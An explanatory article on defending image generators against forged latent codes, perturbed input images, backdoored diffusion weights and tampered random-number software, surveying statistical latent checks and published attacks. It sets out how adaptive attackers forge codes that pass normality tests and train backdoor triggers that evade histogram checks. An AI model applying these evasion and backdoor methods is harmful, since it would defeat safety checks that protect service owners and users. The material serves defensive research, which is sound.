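# Defending image generators against manipulated latent codes and input images

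## What an image generator takes as input and what an attacker can change

An image generator is a neural network that turns numbers into a picture. Some of the numbers encode the user's request, such as a written prompt or an uploaded photograph. The rest normally come from a random-number generator, and most users never see them. Someone who chooses these numbers can steer the picture, sometimes towards one the generator's owner never meant it to produce. The owner can test the input before generating anything, replace it with a safer one, retrain the network so that small changes to the input matter less, or inspect the picture during and after generation.

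Most work on the misuse of image generators concerns the written prompt. *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (2026) sorts existing defences into filters that refuse or rewrite unsafe prompts, changes to the model that suppress unsafe concepts, and checkers that examine the finished image. A prompt filter cannot detect manipulation of an input that is not text. *Security Risk of Misalignment between Text and Image in Multi-modal Model* (2025) describes such an attack, which alters only the input image to obtain forbidden content.

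A *latent code* is the vector, or larger array, of numbers that a generator turns into an image. In training and normal use, latent codes are drawn from a simple distribution called the *prior*. This is usually the standard normal distribution, $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$, in which each number is drawn independently with mean 0 and variance 1.

### From latent code to picture

The generative adversarial network, or GAN, has the shortest path from input to image. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks against each other. A discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from the training data, and a generator $G$ learns to make the discriminator err. After training only the generator matters, and it needs a single pass:

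$$x = G(z), \qquad z \sim p_z$$

Here $x$ is the image, $z$ is the latent code and $p_z$ is the prior, commonly a standard normal or a uniform distribution between −1 and 1. In many published GANs, $z$ has between 100 and about 500 entries. $G$ can take any $z$ as input, but training uses only draws from the prior. The training objective therefore doesn't specify what $G$ should output for a code that the prior would almost never produce.

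A variational autoencoder, or VAE, adds a way in from the image side. In the design of Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, an encoder network reads an image $x$ and returns a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for every entry of the code. The code itself is then

$$z = \mu(x) + \sigma(x) \odot \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and a decoder network turns $z$ back into an image. Training rewards faithful reconstruction and charges a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for codes whose distribution strays from the prior $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$. For a single entry the penalty equals $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \log \sigma^2)$, which is zero only when the mean is 0 and the standard deviation 1. To make a new picture, one skips the encoder, draws $z$ from the prior and decodes it.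 A user who supplies a picture controls $z$ at one remove, and attacks on encoders exploit this by means of small changes to the picture that move the code a long way.

Diffusion models build the picture gradually. During training, a fixed procedure adds a little Gaussian noise to an image at each of $T$ steps until nothing of the image remains, and a network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to predict the noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, used a thousand steps. Generation starts from $x_T$, a draw from the prior $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ with as many entries as the image has, and applies this formula from $t = T$ down to $t = 1$:

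$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - b_t\,\hat{\epsilon}_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sigma_t \xi_t$$

The constant $\alpha_t$, slightly below 1, sets how much of the signal remains after step $t$, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is the product of these constants up to $t$. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ predicts the noise $\hat{\epsilon}_t$ for $x_t$ at step $t$, and the first term subtracts this prediction multiplied by $b_t = (1-\alpha_t)/\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}$. The last term adds a little fresh noise $\xi_t$ at every step except the final one.

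While that last term is present, the starting noise $x_T$ does not fully determine the image, and no single latent space exists, according to *Understanding DDPM Latent Codes Through Optimal Transport* (2022). *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) showed that one can drop the fresh noise and sample deterministically from the same trained network. With this sampler, called DDIM, the image depends only on $x_T$ and the prompt, if there is one. This makes $x_T$ a latent code in the full sense and gives an attacker a definite input to choose. Rectified-flow models, which are newer and related, also follow a deterministic path from prior to image, according to *On Exact Editing of Flow-Based Diffusion Models* (2025).

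Latent diffusion, the design behind Stable Diffusion, moves this process into a compressed space. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first train an autoencoder with encoder $\mathcal{E}$ and decoder $\mathcal{D}$, then run the diffusion on its compressed arrays and decode once at the end:

$$x = \mathcal{D}(z_0), \qquad z_0 \text{ obtained by denoising } z_T \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I) \text{ with } \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y))$$

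For a Stable Diffusion picture of 512 by 512 pixels, $z_T$ has 16,384 entries, while the picture has 786,432 colour values. The term $\tau_\theta(y)$ represents the prompt $y$ as a list of vectors, which the denoising network uses at each step through its cross-attention layers.

In this design, "latent" can mean either the starting noise $z_T$ or the compressed version of a real picture, $\mathcal{E}(x)$. The starting noise follows the standard normal prior, but the compressed picture does not have to, because Rombach and colleagues only slightly penalize its departure from a standard normal, and in one variant they use a different kind of regularization. Testing whether a latent fits the prior therefore suits the starting noise but would make little sense for a compressed picture.

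### Running the generator backwards

Often an honest user already has the picture and wants its latent code. *Inversion* means finding a code from which the generator reproduces a given image, and much image editing depends on it. *Reversible Inversion for Training-Free Exemplar-guided Image Editing* (2025) traces the practice from GANs, where an editor inverts a photograph and shifts the code to change some feature, to diffusion models, where the editor recovers the noise and generates again under a new prompt. This approach is attractive because the generator redraws the whole picture, so the change may fit its surroundings.

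For a GAN the usual method is gradient descent. One picks a target image $x^*$, starts from a random code, and repeatedly nudges the code in whichever direction shrinks the distance $d$ between the generator's output and the target:

$$z \leftarrow z - \eta\,\nabla_z\, d\big(x^*, G(z)\big)$$

with $\eta$ a small step size. The weights of $G$ stay as they are and only the input moves. Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019), in *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, pointed the same calculation at targets unlike anything in the generator's training data, in order to obtain out-of-domain images. Editor and attacker run the same procedure here and differ in the target. A defence cannot simply outlaw inversion without shutting out the editors as well.

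Gradient descent through a long chain of denoising steps is expensive, but a deterministic sampler offers a cheaper route. One DDIM step has the form $x_{t-1} = m_t x_t + n_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$, with $m_t$ and $n_t$ known constants, as Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2026), in *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, write it. Solving for the noisier image gives

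$$x_t = \frac{1}{m_t}\,x_{t-1} - \frac{n_t}{m_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$$

and the difficulty is plain: the unknown $x_t$ stands on both sides. Standard DDIM inversion gets round this by assuming that the network would predict nearly the same noise for $x_{t-1}$ as for $x_t$. It puts $x_{t-1}$ into the network, computes $x_t$, and works outwards step by step from the picture to the starting noise. A more careful variant feeds each estimate of $x_t$ back into the right-hand side until it settles. Zeng and colleagues use gradient descent for the first step out from the clean picture, where the usual assumption is at its worst, and the feedback method for the rest.

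None of these methods is exact. Zeng and colleagues report that earlier researchers saw the noise predicted during inversion drift away from a Gaussian distribution and added corrections to pull it back. The starting noise that an honest editor recovers from a photograph may therefore not look quite like a draw from the prior. A *latent check*, a test that accepts or refuses a latent code before any image is generated, could then reject honest editors' codes as well as attackers'.

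Some editing tools skip inversion. They add enough random noise to partly obscure the uploaded picture, then denoise it under a new prompt. No one chooses the starting noise, but the uploaded picture still shapes the output.

### Points of entry

The table sets out the places where an attacker can interfere, leaving aside the wording of the prompt.

| Point of entry | Who controls it | What the attacker wants | Defence that addresses it |
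|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code or seed | The user, where the service accepts one | An out-of-domain or forbidden image from an unmodified generator | A latent check; moving the code back towards the prior; drawing a fresh code |
| Learned embedding | The user, or whoever shares an embedding file | A concept that a prompt filter would refuse or that the owner has erased | Concept erasure that withstands such inputs; checks during and after generation |
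| Input image | The user, or whoever made the picture that the user uploads | Forbidden content under a harmless prompt, or a ruined edit | A hardened encoder; projection onto images the generator can make; purification; output checks |
| Tampered weights | Whoever trained, fine-tuned or re-uploaded the model | A chosen output whenever a trigger appears in the input | A search for the trigger in noise or weights; a trusted copy of the model |
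| Tampered software | Whoever supplies a package, container or script | The attacker's own picture, whatever the random numbers should have been | Noise from a trusted source; verification of the installed software |

An attacker who can submit a latent code has much more freedom than one who can only choose a seed. A seed is a whole number from which a pseudo-random generator always computes the same starting noise. An attacker limited to seeds can try many and keep the one that works best, but each produces a code that an honest user might have drawn. An attacker who can submit a latent code directly can fill the array with any numbers, so the code can lie far outside the *typical set*, the thin shell where nearly all draws from the prior fall.

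An attacker who can change text embeddings has similar freedom. Words map to a limited set of vectors, but an attacker who works with the vectors directly can use ones that no ordinary phrase produces. Attackers can also use embeddings to find text prompts. *SafeGuider* (2025) describes a testing framework, Ring-A-Bell, that works with harmful concepts in the embedding space to find prompts that look neutral.

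With input images, it is not always obvious who the attacker is. An artist may add a *protective perturbation*, a small change that makes generators edit or imitate the work badly. The artist sees this as a defence against anyone who would clean the picture and then imitate it, but to a service that wants reliable edits, it looks like an attack on the encoder. Largely the same techniques remove protective and malicious perturbations, so a purifier that protects a generator also weakens the artist's protection.

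When a model's weights have been tampered with, the user is the victim rather than, as usual, the attacker. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024) identifies open platforms such as Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a pre-trained model, as an easy way to spread a manipulated one. Such a model behaves normally until a *trigger*, a particular pattern, appears in the prompt, the input image or the starting noise. It then produces the output the attacker chose.

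An attacker can tamper with the software that runs the model and leave even the weights unchanged. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious package that replaces the random number function, so that the model receives noise the attacker chose. Auditing the model file does not reveal the attack, because the file is identical to the official release. The paper proposes drawing the noise from a hardware source and passing it directly to the model, bypassing the compromised function. This helps if the attacker has replaced only that function, but an attacker who can replace one part of the program can probably replace others, including the part that receives the trusted noise. Verifying the software is therefore the more basic defense.

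### What the attacker knows

Interpreting a reported success rate requires knowing two things about the attacker's knowledge. The first is how much access the attacker has to the generator. With *white-box access*, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which inversion by gradient descent requires. With *black-box access*, the attacker sees only the outputs. Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion*, add a grey-box case, in which the attacker can read the intermediate images of the denoising process but not the weights. They call the black-box setting the most realistic, but note that white-box conditions are common in the open-source community. Pasquini and colleagues assumed white-box access because web applications often run the generator on the user's own device to reduce server load, and many use publicly available pre-trained models. A company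 that builds a closed service on a public model should probably assume the same, since an attacker can prepare inputs using the public copy.

Attacks also differ in whether they account for the defence. In a *fixed attack*, the attacker prepares inputs against the undefended generator, and the evaluator then counts how many of them the defence stops. An *adaptive attack* is designed with full knowledge of the defence. Even an attacker who has all the generator's weights mounts only a fixed attack if the attack ignores the defence. Pasquini and colleagues designed an adaptive attack. They assumed that the generator's owner tests each latent code against the prior, so they made agreement with the prior part of what their search optimized. A defence that stops every fixed attack may stop few adaptive ones, so results from fixed attacks alone are weak evidence that it would stop a determined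 attacker.

The adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and what thresholds it uses, but not what random numbers it will draw. Defences that draw a new latent code when generating an image rely on this.

### Who runs the model

Whether a defence can work depends on whose machine it runs on. A hosted service that accepts only prompts can draw its own starting noise, so the user has no latent code to manipulate. The service loses a little control over the noise if it accepts seeds, and nearly all of it if it accepts whole latent codes. A service that edits uploaded pictures computes a latent code from each one, so whoever made the picture can influence the code even if the service doesn't accept codes directly. The service can still run any checks it chooses between upload and output, and the user cannot turn them off.

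Users who run an image generator on their own machine can delete the few lines of code that check latents, filter outputs or draw fresh noise. Concept erasure is somewhat harder to remove because it changes the model's weights rather than adding a separate component, but users who have the weights can train them further to try to restore the concept.

Local checks are still useful when the person who could remove them is the one they protect. For example, someone who downloads a model from a stranger has good reason to look for a planted trigger, and will leave the check running.

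Browser-based generators fall in between. In the scenario Pasquini and colleagues describe, the model runs on the visitor's device, while the website stores and shares the resulting pictures. An attacker can bypass any check in the browser and plant an offensive image on the owner's pages. The owner therefore has to put protection on the server, where pictures arrive for storage.

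## Testing whether a latent code was drawn from the prior

A legitimate random latent code is made by drawing every coordinate independently from the prior. Because this distribution is known exactly, a service that accepts latent codes can test a submitted code without examples of attacks and without running the generator.

The defender can use a classical hypothesis test. The defender chooses a statistic (a number computed from the code, such as its length) and a *false-positive rate* α, the share of genuine codes the defender is willing to refuse. The defender then draws perhaps 100,000 codes from the prior, computes the statistic for each, and finds the range that contains all but a share α of them. The service refuses any code whose statistic falls outside that range. Equivalently, it computes the code's *p-value*, the probability that a code drawn from the prior would give a statistic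 at least as extreme, and refuses the code if this is below α.

At α = 0.05, the service rejects one in twenty codes that were drawn from the prior. This hardly matters if the user's software can draw another code, but it is a serious problem for a user who needs a particular one. Running several tests at 5% each raises the false rejection rate above 5% (up to 15% for three tests), so a defender who combines tests should set their thresholds jointly.

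### The norm test

The simplest statistic is the squared norm, the sum of the squared coordinates. If $z_i$ follows the standard normal distribution, $z_i^2$ has mean 1 and variance $E[z_i^4] - (E[z_i^2])^2 = 3 - 1 = 2$. Since the coordinates are independent, the means and variances add up over all $d$ of them:

$$E\,\|z\|^2 = d, \qquad \mathrm{sd}\,\|z\|^2 = \sqrt{2d}$$

The starting noise of Stable Diffusion has 16,384 coordinates, so the squared norm of a genuine code has mean 16,384 and standard deviation 181. At α = 0.05 the service would accept values between about 16,029 and 16,739. Genuine codes lie about $\sqrt{16{,}384} = 128$ from the origin. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) proves that the standard deviation of this distance approaches $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.7, as the number of coordinates $d$ grows. The typical set is therefore a shell of radius 128 that is a few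 units thick.

The test is more sensitive for longer codes. Enlarging every coordinate by 2% raises the squared norm by about 4%, which is 3.7 standard deviations for a code with 16,384 coordinates but only 0.3 for one with 100.

It may seem more natural to accept codes at which the prior has a high density. The density is proportional to $e^{-\|z\|^2/2}$, so it is highest at the zero vector, where it exceeds the density at a typical code by a factor of about $e^{8192}$. But hardly any draws land near zero, because there is so little room there. The volume of a thin shell of radius $r$ grows as $r^{d-1}$, and the probability of landing in it is proportional to volume times density:

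$$r^{d-1} e^{-r^2/2}$$

The density of the norm is largest at $r = \sqrt{d-1}$, almost exactly 128. The squared norm of the zero vector is 90 standard deviations below the mean, so the norm test rejects it, while a test based on the density of the code itself would rank it above every code drawn from the prior. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) gives the all-zero vector as an example of an input on which a diffusion network may make large errors, because the network was trained on ordinary Gaussian noise.

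*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) defines the typical set through information content: $-\log p(z)$ must be close to its average. For the standard normal prior,

$$-\log p(z) = \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi + \tfrac{1}{2}\|z\|^2$$

which depends on $z$ only through the norm. Under this definition, checking typicality and checking the norm are the same thing, and a code can pass while being absurd in every other respect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) gives the five-dimensional example $[\sqrt{5}, 0, 0, 0, 0]$, whose norm is exactly right. Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024), in *Linear combinations of latents in generative models*, tried a code whose coordinates were all equal, scaled to the most likely norm. Both Stable Diffusion 3 and an earlier Stable Diffusion model failed to produce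 a proper image from it.

The norm test has worked poorly on a related problem, recognising images unlike a model's training data. Researchers proposed mapping each image to a latent code with an invertible generator and measuring how far the code's norm was from $\sqrt{d}$, but they concluded that the method was not effective. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) offers one possible explanation, that the learned mapping was too inaccurate. This problem does not arise when a service checks latent codes, because it knows the prior exactly. However, the norm is still a single number that describes very little of a long vector.

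### Comparing the coordinates with the normal distribution

Drawing one code with 16,384 coordinates is equivalent to drawing 16,384 independent values from a one-dimensional distribution, so a defender can apply ordinary goodness-of-fit tests to a single code.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares $F_d(x)$, the share of coordinates no greater than $x$, with $\Phi(x)$, the share expected under the standard normal distribution. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two over all $x$. At α = 0.05, the largest acceptable gap is about $1.36/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.14 for 100 coordinates, 0.06 for 512 and 0.011 for 16,384.

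The Anderson–Darling test takes account of the gaps at every $x$ and gives more weight to those in the tails:

$$A^2 = d \int \frac{\big(F_d(x) - \Phi(x)\big)^2}{\Phi(x)\,\big(1 - \Phi(x)\big)}\, d\Phi(x)$$

A few extreme coordinates barely change the largest gap but can raise $A^2$ considerably.

The Shapiro–Wilk test sorts the coordinates and measures how well they line up with the values expected of a sorted normal sample. Its statistic $W$ is close to 1 for normal data. Doubling every coordinate, or adding the same constant to all of them, leaves $W$ unchanged, because the test checks only for normality, not for mean 0 and variance 1. A defender should therefore also test the mean and the norm.

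Bodin and colleagues compared such tests on nine kinds of code from which a Stable Diffusion model produced failed images, including the zero vector, constant vectors, evenly spaced values, genuine draws with a changed scale or mean, and draws in which a few coordinates were five times too large. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test separated all nine from genuine draws, with the widest margin of any test. The Cramér–von Mises test, which resembles Anderson–Darling without the extra weight on the tails, also separated all nine. Shapiro–Wilk gave high p-values to several of the bad codes. Bodin and colleagues suspect this is because the test suits smaller samples, though its insensitivity to scale and mean probably contributed. A chi-square test on a 30-bin histogram rejected every bad code but also many genuine ones, and a test of the norm missed most of the bad codes.

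These results favour Kolmogorov–Smirnov as a check against faulty codes. But no one had shaped the nine codes to pass it.

### Forged codes that pass

Pasquini and colleagues designed their adaptive attack to pass such tests. They write the latent check as a validation function $v(z)$, which equals 1 if the code's p-value is at least α and 0 otherwise. To the distance that ordinary inversion minimises, their search adds a penalty:

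$$L(z) = d\big(x^*, G(z)\big) + \rho(z), \qquad \rho(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \omega_i \big(\mu_i - m_i(z)\big)^2$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th moment of the prior, the expected value of a coordinate raised to the power $i$. The term $m_i(z)$ is the corresponding average over the coordinates of the code, and $\omega_i$ is a weight. The first four moments of the standard normal distribution are 0, 1, 0 and 3. The attack used four moments for a normal prior and six for a uniform one. Earlier researchers had used a similar penalty on the mean and standard deviation to make ordinary inversion more accurate.

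The experiments covered two kinds of GAN, the unconditional DCGAN and the ACGAN, which also receives a class label. The defender chose this label, and the attacker could not change it. The training sets were CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles), SVHN (house numbers) and ColorMNIST (handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds). The latent codes had 100, 256 or 512 coordinates. The targets were 128 images from four other datasets, which included faces, shoes and handwritten characters.

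At α = 0.05, at least 99% of the forged codes passed in every configuration. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Shapiro–Wilk and Anderson–Darling tests led to the same decisions, and the published figures are for Anderson–Darling. The penalty contains none of these tests, so matching a few moments was enough to pass all three. Fixing the class label didn't prevent the attack, although the ACGAN's reconstructions were less accurate.

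The table gives the mean squared error between target and output for the DCGANs with a normal prior, on pixel values from 0 to 1. The error without the penalty is in brackets.

| Training set | 100 coordinates | 256 coordinates | 512 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0106 (0.0089) | 0.0051 (0.0039) | 0.0037 (0.0027) |
| SVHN | 0.0186 (0.0115) | 0.0114 (0.0070) | 0.0095 (0.0053) |
| ColorMNIST | 0.0631 (0.0405) | 0.0529 (0.0292) | 0.0437 (0.0259) |

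For CIFAR-10 with 512 coordinates, the penalty raised the squared error from 0.0027 to 0.0037. The typical pixel error rose from about 5% to 6% of the brightness range, so the attacker could pass the check with very little loss of accuracy. The squared error rose more for SVHN, by 60 to 80%, but the targets remained recognisable.

The attack failed on ColorMNIST. The forged codes passed the tests, but the generators could not reproduce the target images even without the penalty. A pass rate of 100% therefore doesn't mean that the attacker got the intended image every time. Pasquini and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of variety in the training images, because they found that reconstruction error fell as the entropy of the training set rose. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three training sets. They also mention, without giving figures, that GANs with a ResNet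 architecture resisted the attack even when trained on CIFAR-10, and they conjecture that the architecture is responsible.

The paper doesn't report how often codes found without the penalty pass the tests, so it is unclear how many attackers unaware of the check would be stopped. There is little doubt about the answer for attackers who know about the check, at least for codes of this size.

### Codes that fit too well

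The near-perfect pass rate is itself a clue. The calculation that follows is not from Pasquini and colleagues, but it uses their figures. At α = 0.05 an honest code passes with probability 0.95. The probability that 128 honest codes all pass is

$$0.95^{128} \approx 0.0014$$

and on average six or seven of them would fail. A service that looked at all 128 submissions together could notice that they fit the prior better than chance allows.

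Under honest use, the probability of an unbroken run of acceptances falls below 1% only after 90 submissions. The p-values are more informative, because for honest codes they spread evenly between 0 and 1. The probability that ten honest codes all have p-values above 0.9 is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. The service can also apply a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the squared norms of many submissions, to see whether they vary as much as they should. *Spectral Collapse in Diffusion Inversion* (Bourriez, Vérine and Genovesio, 2026) uses a test of this kind on latent norms to judge inversion methods.

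Pooling would also reveal small errors that the forged codes share. Pasquini and colleagues found that for a normal prior, the second moment of their codes was slightly too high and the fourth slightly too low. If the second moment is 2% too high, the error in one code of 512 coordinates is a third of a standard error, too small for any test to detect. Over 128 such codes, it is more than three and a half standard errors.

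An attacker can avoid most of this by submitting few codes or by spreading them over many accounts. A more careful attacker matches the statistics of each forged code to those of a different genuine draw instead of to the theoretical values. The p-values of the forged codes would then vary like those of honest ones. People who optimise noise for ordinary purposes have also had to avoid fitting it too closely. *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (Hwang, Kim and Sung, 2025) fits averages over groups of 16 frequencies, because fitting every frequency to its most likely strength would remove the natural variation.

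### The order of the coordinates

The norm, the moments and the goodness-of-fit tests depend only on which values a code contains, not on their positions. Stable Diffusion, to give an example that is again not taken from the literature, arranges its 16,384 starting values in four layers of 64 by 64. If someone sorts each layer of a genuine draw so that the smallest values fill the top rows and the largest fill the bottom rows, the squared norm, every moment and all three goodness-of-fit statistics stay exactly the same. The sorted code therefore passes whenever the original draw would have passed, even though each layer is now a smooth gradient, which chance would practically never produce.

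Such patterns affect the picture. *OSVE* (2026), a paper on video editing, describes inverted latents whose individual values look normally distributed but whose arrangement retains the coarse layout of the source image. This layout steers the denoising back towards the source. An attacker could presumably arrange the values to encode a different layout.

A defence against reordering has to test whether neighbouring values are correlated. For $d = 16{,}384$ independent values, the estimated correlation between neighbours has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d} \approx 0.008$. A true correlation of 0.05 would hardly be visible in the noise, but it is about six standard deviations from zero.

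Wang and colleagues use the Box–Pierce statistic, which combines correlations at several distances:

$$Q = d \sum_{l=1}^{L} \hat\rho_l^{\,2}$$

Here $\hat\rho_l$ is the estimated correlation between values $l$ places apart. For independent values, $Q$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with mean $L$, and any real correlation makes $Q$ grow in proportion to $d$. Wang and colleagues show the advantage over the norm with a sequence that repeats two numbers whose squares add up to 2. Its norm matches the prior's typical value, but $Q$ is very large because values two places apart are identical. They developed the test to detect unfamiliar images, where it had the best average rank among the methods they compared. It worked better when they counted only vertical correlations, since the other distances mostly contributed noise. A defender of a diffusion model could similarly choose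 distances that correspond to neighbours in the array.

The alternative is to examine the spectrum. A Fourier transform splits the array into waves of different frequencies, and independent normal values have the same expected power at every frequency. The sorted layers in the example would have far too much power at the lowest ones. Hwang and colleagues tested this approach by optimising a checkerboard pattern towards the prior. With penalties on the norm, on kurtosis (a fourth-moment measure) or on the mean and variance, a strong checkerboard remained after 10,000 steps. Their own penalty, which combined moments and the spectrum, turned the pattern into something that looked like noise.

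Their formula would nevertheless make a poor latent check as it stands. Hwang and colleagues shuffle the values at random before computing the spectrum, reasoning that independent values should look the same in any order. But once shuffled, the sorted code has the same distribution as the genuine draw it came from, so the shuffled spectrum cannot distinguish the two. The test proposed by Tang and colleagues has the same flaw. They cut the code into short pieces, check their mean and covariance, and repeat this for 100 random permutations of the coordinates, so their result also depends only on the values present. A latent check has to compute the spectrum of the array in the order it arrived, as Seo and colleagues do with a two-dimensional Fourier transform.

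Spatial tests are less useful for a GAN, because its latent code is normally a plain list of numbers in which adjacent positions have no special relation.

### Tests that became penalties

Much of the recent work on these statistics comes from people who want to steer a generator by searching for starting noise that yields, say, a brighter or more attractive picture. They test the noise to keep the search close to the prior. Tang and colleagues showed why this is necessary by optimising the brightness of a picture of a "black duck". After 50 steps without a constraint, the duck was white. Using their test as a penalty slowed the optimisation a little but kept the pictures much closer to the prompt. *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generation via Inference-Time Prompt-Noise Optimization* (2024) uses the same mean and covariance statistics to keep the noise plausible while steering the output away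 from unsafe content.

Seo and colleagues combined penalties on the norm, on correlations between shuffled coordinates and on the unshuffled spectrum. They tested this combination on models that predict video for robots, with up to 921,600 noise values. With all three penalties, the search could still change what happened in the video. In robot manipulation, it raised the share of possible task failures that appeared in the predictions from 54% to 94%.

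An adaptive attacker can adopt the same penalties, which weakens latent checks. Hwang and colleagues point out that classical statistics such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov are not differentiable, which makes them awkward to include in a gradient search. Pasquini and colleagues avoided this problem by using moments, and the spectrum is already differentiable. However, a penalty only discourages deviations, and a low value doesn't guarantee that the code would pass a strict test, as Hwang and colleagues acknowledge of their own penalty. The steering experiments therefore make it likely that forged diffusion noise can pass a combined check, but they don't give an acceptance rate comparable to the one for GANs. Even for noise that passes, *MIRA* (2025) points out that closeness in the noise space does not imply closeness in the distribution of images.

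### Honest codes that fail

Stricter tests also reject more codes from honest editors. Bodin and colleagues inverted 200 photographs and applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at a false-positive rate of 0.001. When the inversion used few steps, most p-values were $10^{-50}$ or lower. With enough steps, the p-values rose to levels found among genuine draws from the prior, but many codes that reproduced their photographs well still failed the test.

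Tests of spatial correlation are likely to reject editors' codes more often, because inversion tends to leave traces of the picture in the noise. *There and Back Again* (2024) found much stronger correlations in codes from DDIM inversion than in true noise, across several diffusion architectures. Bourriez and colleagues found the problem especially severe for sketches and low-resolution images, which contain little fine detail. Inversion methods that add fresh randomness reduced the correlation between patches in every comparison, but the edited pictures were then less faithful to their sources.

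So a threshold strict enough to catch reordered noise may reject a large share of legitimate edits, even if it rejects only one random draw in a thousand. A service that supports editing should measure its false-positive rate on inverted photographs as well as on draws from the prior. It can avoid much of the conflict by inverting users' photographs itself and applying the strict test only to codes that users submit directly.

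## Checking a diffusion model's starting noise for a planted trigger

Checks on a latent code's norm or histogram are designed to detect input that would mislead an unmodified generator. If someone has tampered with a diffusion model's weights so that it responds to a trigger in the starting noise, much subtler input becomes dangerous. Researchers call this hidden response a *backdoor*.

*Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) describes a start-up that downloads a tampered model, fine-tunes it and sells access to it. An attacker who knows the trigger can make the service produce an offensive or illegal picture. To do this, the attacker must get noise containing the trigger into the model, either through a service that accepts latent codes or through a tampered random-number function on the machine.

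Triggered noise must have a different distribution from ordinary noise. If the two distributions were the same, the model would produce the attacker's picture just as often from ordinary noise. But the difference may be very small, which makes it hard for a defender to detect.

### How a shifted mean works as a trigger

In ordinary training, the noisy version of an image $x_0$ at step $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

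BadDiffusion, an attack from 2023, adds a second set of training examples. Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TERD*, give its noising formula as

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x^* + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon + \big(1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\big)\,r$$

Here $x^*$ is the attacker's target picture and $r$ is the trigger, an array of the same size. The coefficient $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ is close to 1 at the first steps, so the trigger barely appears, and close to 0 by the last step, when the target has vanished and only $\epsilon + r$ remains. The network learns to turn noise with mean $r$ into $x^*$ and noise with mean 0 into ordinary pictures.

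TrojDiff, also from 2023, scales down the random part as well, so its triggered noise is $\gamma\epsilon + r$ with $\gamma$ below 1. Its target can be a single picture or a whole class, such as horses. An and colleagues point out that TrojDiff needs a different denoising formula when the trigger is present. The attacker must therefore control the sampler as well as the noise, whereas BadDiffusion works with the usual sampler.

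The triggers in these early attacks were recognisable pictures or shapes, such as a stop sign, a pair of glasses or Hello Kitty. Adding one to the noise changes many values at once, which shifts their overall distribution.

### Comparing histograms

Sui, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *DisDet*, based a latent check on this change. The defender draws clean noise and sorts its values into a histogram with 50 bins. When someone submits noise, the defender makes a histogram of that too, and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

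$$D = \sum_{b=1}^{50} p_b \log\frac{p_b}{q_b}$$

where $p_b$ is the share of the submitted values that fall in bin $b$ and $q_b$ is the share for clean noise. The score $D$ is zero only if the histograms are identical. Even clean noise scores above zero, because a finite sample never fills the bins in exactly the expected proportions. The defender therefore scores many clean arrays and sets the threshold at their mean plus three standard deviations.

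For models trained on CIFAR-10, whose noise arrays have 3,072 values, the clean scores had a mean of 0.031 and a standard deviation of 0.012, which gives a threshold of 0.067. The arrays for CelebA, a set of face photographs, were four times as large, so chance differences between histograms were smaller, and the threshold was 0.016. The false-positive rate is around 0.2%.

The check rejected every array that contained one of the known triggers. Without the check, TrojDiff succeeded in 87 to 100% of attempts. But these attacks were fixed, and Sui and colleagues then designed an adaptive one. They trained the trigger to keep the score low, then trained the model to respond to it. The results for CIFAR-10 were as follows:

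| Starting noise | Average score | Share that passes | Attack success with the check running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.031 | 99.8% | – |
| TrojDiff, fixed trigger | 0.183 | 0% | 0% |
| BadDiffusion, fixed trigger | 0.269 | 0% | 0% |
| Trigger trained against the check | 0.025 | 99.9% | 80–82% for any horse, 99.9% for one particular picture |

On CelebA the trained trigger passed 99.8% of the time and succeeded in 85 to 99.8% of attempts. The model's normal output did not reveal the tampering either. Sui and colleagues measured that output with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when generated pictures are more like real ones. In the horse experiment, the FID was 4.44 for the tampered model and 4.60 for the original.

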